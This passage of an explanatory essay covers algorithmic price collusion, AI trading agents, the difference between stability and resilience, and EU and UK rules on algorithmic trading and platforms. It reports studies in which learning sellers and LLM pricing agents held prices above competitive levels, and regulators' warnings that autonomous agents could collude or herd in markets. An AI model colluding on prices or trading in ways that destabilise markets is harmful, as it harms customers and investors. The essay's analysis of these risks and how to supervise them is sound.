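In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market, then switched off learning and examined their strategies. Prices were again high, averaging about 1.78 euros, a fifth above the competitive level. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

The prices are an equilibrium only in the sense that they have stopped moving. A seller that planned its whole sequence of prices against its partner's fixed strategy could have raised its profit by 17.5% on average. In every pair but one, at least one seller could have gained this way.

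The sellers also started a price war after a forced price increase, much as they did after a cut, and this is hard to explain as a way to protect a cartel. In 89% of pairs, every combination of starting prices led back to the same final price or cycle of prices, so the return to high prices after a cut would have followed any other disturbance too.

Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They found that after a small price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before recovering, and they considered this hard to explain as a mechanical return. But price wars also follow price increases, which weakens that argument. The two teams also trained their sellers differently, but when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4%. The evidence for high prices is much stronger than the evidence that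 threats sustain them.

Customers pay the same whether or not the threat of punishment keeps prices high, but the cause affects what a regulator should look for. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can settle on high prices without any punishment, so a test that looks for punishment can miss these cases. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes earlier work in which algorithms with too little memory to encode a threat still reached high prices.

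### What happens outside these simulations?

It is unclear whether real sellers use such algorithms. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) objects that most experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that sellers widely use it to set prices.

The best-known field evidence comes from a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. Pricing software raised margins only at stations with competitors. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened only when all of the competitors had adopted the software. Weaker competition is a more plausible explanation than better demand prediction, which should have raised margins at isolated stations too, although the German study can't show what the software had learned.

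Large language models could make such pricing more common because they need no long training in a particular market. Keppo and colleagues gave copies of DeepSeek-R1 the job of setting prices. Two patient sellers charged well above the competitive level, but many differences between sellers reduced the effect:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient LLMs | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
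| One with less data about its rival | 7% |
| A patient LLM and a Q-learning seller | 2 to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller LLM, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient LLMs | 36% |
| Five patient LLMs | 3% |

Details of the software around the model can also reverse the result. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller wins every customer. Most conventional learning algorithms ended up pricing near cost. LLMs that saw the full price history and chose a new price every round kept prices high. When LLMs instead saw summaries and chose a mixture of prices every 25 rounds, their competition pushed prices down towards cost. An inspector who checked only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

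Instructions alone may not stop LLM sellers from colluding on prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports that a warning in the instructions only partly lowered prices. Subtracting expected legal damages from the sellers' payoffs brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a seller that priced at random lowered them most. These results are preliminary and come from one model.

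Some companies have started using LLMs to set real prices. Keppo and colleagues mention that Anthropic let Claude set prices in a small shop and that Delta Airlines uses generative AI for some domestic fares. They also say these deployments are too recent to have produced large-scale public data. Nobody has yet established that LLM sellers have raised prices together in a real market.

### Traders that hold back

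Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied reactive speculators that raised their profits by trading less aggressively against one another. As a result, their private information about an asset took longer to be reflected in its price, and other investors traded at less accurate prices.

Dou and colleagues identify two ways this can happen. In one, speculators use price triggers to punish anyone who stops cooperating, as the planning speculators did. The other is a learning error much like the hot stove effect. After a few unlucky losses, the algorithms stop making bold trades that would usually be profitable, so they all trade cautiously and profit. The ECB researchers contrast this shared gain with the run on their simulated fund, in which coordination left the algorithms worse off.

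In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which the Wharton researchers themselves say is absent. The objection to the word is reasonable, but it doesn't help the investors on the other side of the trades.

A market operator can still aim for stability but choose a different quantity to stabilise. An operator that wants reliable supply and low margins has good reason to admit a new seller, even if this makes prices unstable for a month.

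### Fires, floods and borrowed money

With learning switched off, most pairs of Q-learning sellers that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested returned to their old prices within five rounds of a forced price cut. But when the researchers gave the sellers new partners, with learning still off, the average price fell 80% of the way to the competitive level.

The ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished stability from resilience in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973). He called a system more stable the faster it returns to equilibrium and the less it fluctuates. Later writers often call this stability "engineering resilience" and Holling's resilience "ecological resilience", and USGS's *Ecological resilience* (2016) warns against confusing them. A ball in a narrow, steep-sided ditch is more stable but less resilient than one in a wide valley, because it returns to the bottom faster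 but a smaller push gets it out.

Holling and Meffe (1996) argue that managers can damage resilience by successfully suppressing ordinary variation. Fire control is one example. Suppose a hectare of forest accumulates a tonne of dead wood a year, and small fires burn it off every ten years. If firefighters put out every fire for 60 years, the first fire they can't stop has 60 tonnes to burn instead of 10.

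Flood control can increase the potential damage from a flood. A levee keeps out ordinary floods, so people build houses behind it. If the number of houses grows from 50 to 2,000, one flood over the levee can do more harm than a century of smaller ones. Holling and Meffe's "Golden Rule" is to keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation in a system. They expect more from incentives than from further control.

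In a financial market, calmer prices can lead funds to borrow more, which makes a crash more damaging. Suppose a fund's program borrows to buy shares until an ordinary day's price movement could cost the fund 2% of its own money. If prices usually move by 1% a day, the fund holds 2 euros of shares for each euro of its own. If other algorithms reduce the usual movement to 0.5%, it holds 4 euros. A 20% crash then costs the fund 80% of its own money instead of 40%.

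Learning algorithms can also miss useful information when their designers suppress variation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain that as random experiments faded out, the sellers in their study stopped trying unusual prices and never corrected their estimates for those prices. Similarly, a video site that never shows clips that might be unpopular will have little information about what to show when tastes change.

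*The Pathology of Command and Control* argues that even the theory's founding works state it inconsistently and informally, which makes it hard to test. The theory also doesn't apply to every controller. A thermostat can suppress small temperature changes for decades without making a large one more likely, because nothing builds up. The designer needs to find out whether the small disturbances were removing something dangerous, like dead wood or debt, or providing information that the algorithm will need later.

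It is also not always acceptable to let small disturbances happen. A power company can't cut off a street every week to keep its customers prepared, but it can run drills, just as foresters can burn dead wood on a calm day. Similarly, a video site can choose 1% of its recommendations at random. If those are half as engaging as the others, the site loses 0.5% of its engagement but gains data about clips it would otherwise ignore.

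### What stability freezes in place

A rule that keeps a system near its present state tends to favour whoever is already doing well. Suppose a video site prevents sudden surges by limiting each creator's growth in views to 10% a week. A newcomer with 10 views a day whose clips deserve 1,000 has to wait 49 weeks to reach that level, while established creators lose almost nothing.

Early accidents can have lasting effects too. The sellers studied by Calvano and colleagues started out identical, but in 37% of runs they settled on constant prices that differed from each other. When one seller had lower costs, the less efficient seller got a disproportionate share of the gain from high prices. Competition would have shifted more sales to the efficient seller.

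Safety rules can protect early designs in a similar way. Texas's ride-through rule exempts most data centres that were already running, so newer sites bear more of the cost of protecting a grid they all use. The exemption avoids expensive alterations but leaves the older equipment connected.

These effects aren't inevitable, because a rule can stabilise a total without preserving everybody's share of it. For example, the Internet's rule for sharing a link prevents overload and brings the senders' rates closer together. A designer who has to protect an existing arrangement can at least set a date when the protection ends unless somebody makes a new case for it.

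Stability also reduces output. If a sole owner of the pool has a discount factor of 0.95, taking 50 units every round forever is worth 1,000 units today, while taking 45 is worth 900. If an accident removes one unit at the start, the pool can recover under the lower harvest, but a fixed harvest of 50 reduces its value to about 291. If no other accident is possible, leaving the extra five units each round as a safety margin is worthwhile when the probability of this one is above about 14%. An owner who can measure the stock and adjust the harvest doesn't need the margin, however likely the accident is.

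### Stability of what, and for whom?

A designer who wants a stable system has to decide which quantity should stay stable. Suppose a food-delivery app's couriers can deliver 300 meals an hour, and on a rainy Friday customers order 400 an hour. Without more couriers, the app can't keep both its delivery fee and its waiting times steady. The queue grows by 100 meals an hour if the fee stays the same, but the app can keep waiting times steady by raising the fee until orders fall to 300 an hour.

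The designer has to specify which disturbances the system should withstand. A delivery app that can handle a third more orders when it rains may still fail if a bridge closes and every trip takes twice as long, even if demand hasn't changed. Preparing for both costs more than preparing for rain alone, and no amount of spare capacity covers every possible event.

Whether an outcome counts as stable also depends on the period over which it is judged. A delivery app can bring out more couriers within an hour by offering extra pay. If it recovers the money by paying less on quiet days, it may run smoothly every Friday this winter but have too few couriers by next winter.

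The designer has to decide who should benefit from stability. A delivery app could give customers a constant fee and a 30-minute delivery by keeping 40 spare couriers waiting unpaid outside restaurants. Its reports would show a stable service, and the harm to the couriers would appear only if the app also measured their hourly earnings.

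## Which laws and supervisors require algorithms to protect the wider system?

The food-delivery company could report a stable service without counting its couriers' earnings because nobody required it to count them. European law, by contrast, requires trading firms and large online platforms to consider some kinds of harm beyond their own business, though mostly one company at a time. The Bank of England has begun to study the combined effects of many algorithms, but in November 2026 it was still relying on surveys, simulations and warnings.

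### What a trading firm must check

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has applied since January 2018. Article 17 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have controls that stop their systems from sending faulty orders or otherwise contributing to a disorderly market. They must also tell their national regulator that they trade this way, and the regulator can ask for details of their strategies, limits and tests.

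A technical standard, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, turns this duty into specific checks. Among other things, a firm must:

- test an algorithm away from the live market, then release it with preset limits, for example on the positions it may build up;
- block orders whose price, value or volume is outside set bounds;
- monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem;
- have a *kill function* that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders;
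- test every year whether its systems can cope with twice the messages and twice the trading volume of their busiest time in the past six months.

These checks are suited to accidents like the one at Knight Capital, an American trading firm. On 1 August 2012, the firm's faulty software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, which cost it more than $460 million. A working position limit or quickly cancelling all orders would have prevented most of the loss.

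They are less useful when every program works as its owner intended. The ten funds that set selling limits from 99 euros down to 90 could each pass the yearly test and still cause a chain of sales. Doubling the traffic through one fund's computers shows whether they cope, but not what happens when the other nine funds sell too. Under the standard, an algorithm must also not contribute to disorderly trading, so a regulator could object to a fund's selling rule. But the danger comes from the funds' rules in combination, and a fund that tests alone doesn't know the other funds' rules.

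Article 17 does include a duty meant to keep buyers in the market. A firm whose algorithms regularly offer both to buy and to sell must sign an agreement with the trading venue and keep making offers for at least half of the trading day, a minimum set by another technical standard. The duty lapses in exceptional circumstances, including volatility extreme enough to trigger the venue's safeguards for most of the instruments in a trading segment. It therefore gives the least protection in conditions like the worst minutes of the 2010 flash crash.

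Trading venues have the duty that comes closest to covering the joint behaviour of algorithms. Under Article 48, they must be able to halt or restrict trading when prices move sharply, whoever caused the movement. This protects the market only after the algorithms have begun to move prices.

In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, issued a briefing on supervising algorithmic trading. ESMA uses such briefings to bring national supervisors' expectations closer together, and they add no legal duties.

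American rules also place duties on both brokers and exchanges. The SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. The SEC enforced the rule against Knight, which paid $12 million in 2013. The CFTC proposed detailed rules for algorithmic traders in 2015 but withdrew them in 2020. It then adopted principles that require futures exchanges to make their own rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions.

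### Platforms that must assess their own design

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks that arise from how their services work and how people use them. These risks include harm to elections, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. The assessment must cover the companies' recommender systems. They must carry it out at least once a year, and also before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks.

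Article 35 then requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, which can include changing the recommender. Both articles are in force, and the European Commission can fine a company that breaches them up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Clicks and watch time don't measure most of the harms on the list, so the Act makes companies examine effects that their algorithms' objectives leave out.

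The Commission has applied these articles to features that may be addictive. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that gave people points for watching and liking videos, because it suspected that TikTok had launched the points scheme without properly assessing the risk of addiction. In August TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU, which ended the case.

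A broader case against TikTok concerns the main app. In preliminary findings of February 2026, the Commission criticised the app's endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It thought that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time children spend on the app at night, and would need to change the app's basic design. TikTok can inspect the evidence and reply before any ruling, and the Commission can accept commitments instead of finding a breach.

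The Commission also opened proceedings on Facebook and Instagram in May 2024 to investigate, among other things, whether their design encourages addictive behaviour in children.

In this Act, "systemic" refers to the scale of the harm to society, and each provider assesses its own service. If three apps each keep a teenager awake for 20 minutes, each provider may judge its own effect tolerable, even though the teenager loses an hour of sleep. Article 45 partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission invite several large platforms to draw up a code of conduct for a risk they share. But the Commission can only invite them, so companies that compete for users' time in the evening would have to agree to any limit on their combined notifications.

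### The AI Act's narrower meaning

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or its possible effects on health, safety, security, rights or society. It must also be able to spread widely through products built on the model. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce EU-level systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

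This could cover some interactions between deployed systems, because the Act's preamble mentions the danger that one event could set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city or field of activity. A provider whose model advises thousands of investors would therefore have reason to examine what happens if all the copies recommend selling at once.

However, each provider is responsible for its own models. If half of the investors use one company's model and half use another's, neither company can test the two together without the other's help. This gap could matter, because the limited evidence discussed earlier suggests that capable models from different companies may trade alike. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses doesn't close the gap, because it includes credit scoring but not trading.

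### What worries the Bank of England

Britain kept much the same rules on algorithmic trading when it left the EU. The job of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) is to look for risks to the financial system as a whole, and its members have become more worried about AI agents.

In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet from AI in financial markets. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, by the journalist Les Commons, reports that Hall wanted to watch for herding and closer links between important markets. He said that if the Bank saw a problem, it would tend to speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators. By November 2026, Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns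 AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

The FPC published its own assessment two weeks later. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites recent incidents as evidence that agents are hard to control, both individually and in groups. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee regards the use of agents in systemically important functions as limited so far, but wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. The committee also warns that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if each agent does what its owner intended.

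Suppose a bank holds £10 billion of savings and can pay out £1.5 billion at short notice. Apps manage a fifth of the savings and move each customer's money to whichever bank pays the most interest. If a rival raises its rate one evening, the apps could try to withdraw £2 billion before the bank's staff arrive for work. Moving the money would get each customer a better rate, but the bank could not pay all of them at short notice and might fail.

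A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, supports the view that few firms have given agents this much freedom. Of the firms that answered in full, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) puts the number of full responses at 105, so 2% is about two firms.

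Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. These figures cover only the firms that took part, and they count firms rather than money. If one of the two firms with broadly autonomous agents were a very large trader, their 2% share of firms would understate the risk.

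### Possible brakes

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave a speech called *Agents of change* at a European Central Bank conference in Sintra, Portugal. Breeden (2026) warned that agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond in similar ways to the same prompts or triggers. She raised three questions for research without proposing a rule: whether markets that use agents are resilient enough, whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

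A market-wide kill switch that stopped only AI agents could remove most of the buyers, as many firms' automatic pauses did in the flash crash. Exchanges can already halt all trading, so a separate switch would be most useful when a few agents have gone wrong and others can replace them.

Adding public goals to the agents' objectives would take effect earlier, before prices had moved far. But suppose a fund's agent sells slowly in a falling market and gives up £1 million, while its rivals' agents sell at once. The fund loses customers to them, and the price falls anyway. Few firms would accept such an objective voluntarily, so a regulator would have to impose it on all of them and check that their agents followed it.

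The Bank is studying herding with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The partners are building a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios, according to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). They will compare the models with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make decisions more or less alike. A short BIS outline, also titled *Project Logos*, adds that they aim to examine how agents amplify stress and to explore interventions that change the agents' behaviour. The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and gave no results.

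Fixed rules can herd too, as the ten funds did, so a regulator needs the comparison to know whether replacing rules with language models makes herding worse. But the answer may depend on details that the researchers choose. In the pricing experiments by Bichler and colleagues, prices fell from high to competitive levels when the researchers changed how often the models acted and what information they received. Project Logos could identify such conditions in a simulation, but it could not show how many real firms meet them.

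The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together central banks, regulators and finance ministries from major economies. In June 2026, Breeden notes, it began consulting on sound practices for financial institutions adopting AI. The 12 practices, according to Business Quarter, cover areas including management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. An institution can improve in all four of these areas without knowing what its competitors' algorithms do. The FSB also cannot make law, so the practices would bind firms only where national authorities turned them into rules.

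### Was the Bank waiting to see?

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused Britain's financial authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI. It wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, and the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as *critical third parties* by the end of the year. That status lets regulators oversee suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system.

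The Bank rejected the charge in a letter dated 1 April. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) lists years of work, including a 2022 discussion paper, principles for managing the risks of banks' models, regular surveys and the simulations of trading agents. Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable and said the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational testing. She confirmed that the Treasury had designated no critical third parties, although officials were gathering evidence.

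The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed some of the Bank's work but was perplexed by the Treasury's "apparent inertia", according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). A Treasury minister expected the first designation decisions in 2026.

The Bank had done more than wait, but most of the work described in its letter was research, guidance and discussions with firms. None of it required traders to show how their algorithms would behave together. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was still considering such a stress test.

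The Bank also defends *technology-agnostic* rules, which set the outcome a firm must achieve whatever software it uses. Such rules don't go out of date each time the software changes. Article 17 of MiFID II predates today's language models and still applies if an investment firm lets one place trades. A special rule for AI would also have to define AI, and firms could redesign their software to fall just outside the definition.

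Regulators and firms have both supported this approach. Many firms that replied to the 2022 paper saw no regulatory barrier to adopting AI safely. This suggests the rules allow innovation, but it is weak evidence that they protect everyone else, because the firms were judging rules that bind them. According to Legal 500, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Treasury Committee in October 2026 that his priority was to make full use of existing powers and that the FCA was not asking for new ones on AI.

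Rathi did identify a gap, which is that tools that give general information instead of a personal recommendation are outside financial regulation altogether. A chatbot's general answer could therefore prompt many similar sales without counting as regulated advice. Breeden was also more cautious in Sintra than in her letter. She said authorities had not designed the existing frameworks with autonomous agents in mind, and that it was unrealistic to expect a person to approve every action.

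The powers over critical third parties leave another gap because they concern suppliers that fail or suffer disruption, while a model that never breaks down can still lead many funds to make the same mistake. The FCA plans to extend its incident reporting to significant AI failures and near-misses, but firms may have nothing to report if all their programs worked as designed.

Rules written specifically for AI wouldn't necessarily solve this. Many hedge funds already use borrowed money to follow similar strategies in several countries' government bond markets. The Bank of England reports that funds cutting such positions contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs in 2026. A technology-neutral rule on dangerous combinations of trades could cover both these funds and AI agents. The present rules mostly don't test how traders affect the market as a group.

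### What a duty to the whole system would need

A supervisor would first need data that no single firm has. MiFID II already requires firms to mark each order an algorithm generates and to identify the algorithm. An authority can use these records to find out which algorithms at different firms sold in the same second, but the records don't show whether those algorithms used the same language model or news feed.

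Firms could report these dependencies to a register. In the British survey, the three largest suppliers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of such supplier relationships, so the register might quickly reveal important overlaps. The supervisor would have to keep it confidential, because rival firms that could read one another's strategies might find it easier to copy them or to keep prices high together.

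The supervisor would then have to test the algorithms together. The Bank has some experience of doing this with people. In an exercise that ended in 2024, about 50 banks, funds, insurers and other firms described how they would respond to a severe market shock, then reconsidered after learning how the others had responded. Some funds expected to borrow more from banks than the banks would have lent. If three funds each plan to borrow £10 billion in a crisis from a bank that will lend £15 billion in total, each plan could work alone, but together they require twice what the bank will lend.

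For algorithms, the supervisor could connect the programs to one simulated market, so that each program's trades change the prices the others receive. Each of the ten funds lowers the price by 1 euro when tested alone, but together they lower it by 10. The firms would have to supply the versions they use, with the same instructions and data. They would also have to repeat the test after major updates, and run it many times because copies of one language model can make different choices in the same situation. This would be expensive, so a supervisor might begin with the largest traders and the most widely used models.

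Someone must also be answerable for harm that no single firm caused. Suppose 20 firms' agents all sell on the same afternoon and each lowers the price by half a per cent. The total fall of 10% ruins a pension fund that could survive a fall of at most 9%. Without any one of the firms, the price would still have fallen by 9.5% and the fund would still have failed. A court that asked only whether the fund would have survived without a particular firm's sales would therefore clear all 20.

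The law could instead divide the cost among firms according to how much each sold, but that would also punish firms that had good reasons to sell and didn't know others were selling. Even this would require a record of who acted for whom. According to Business Quarter, the FPC regards liability and compensation for agents' transactions as unresolved, and financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction and what authority it had.

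Another possibility is to make one body responsible for preventing the combination, as grid operators are for keeping supply and demand in balance. The FPC is the closest British equivalent, and it can already make recommendations to the Treasury and regulators. For this role, it would need the power to demand the joint tests and to make firms change programs that had passed every test when tested alone. Parliament would also have to decide how to judge the committee's mistakes. If MPs blamed it for every crash but never for a needless restriction, it would have good reason to restrict too much.
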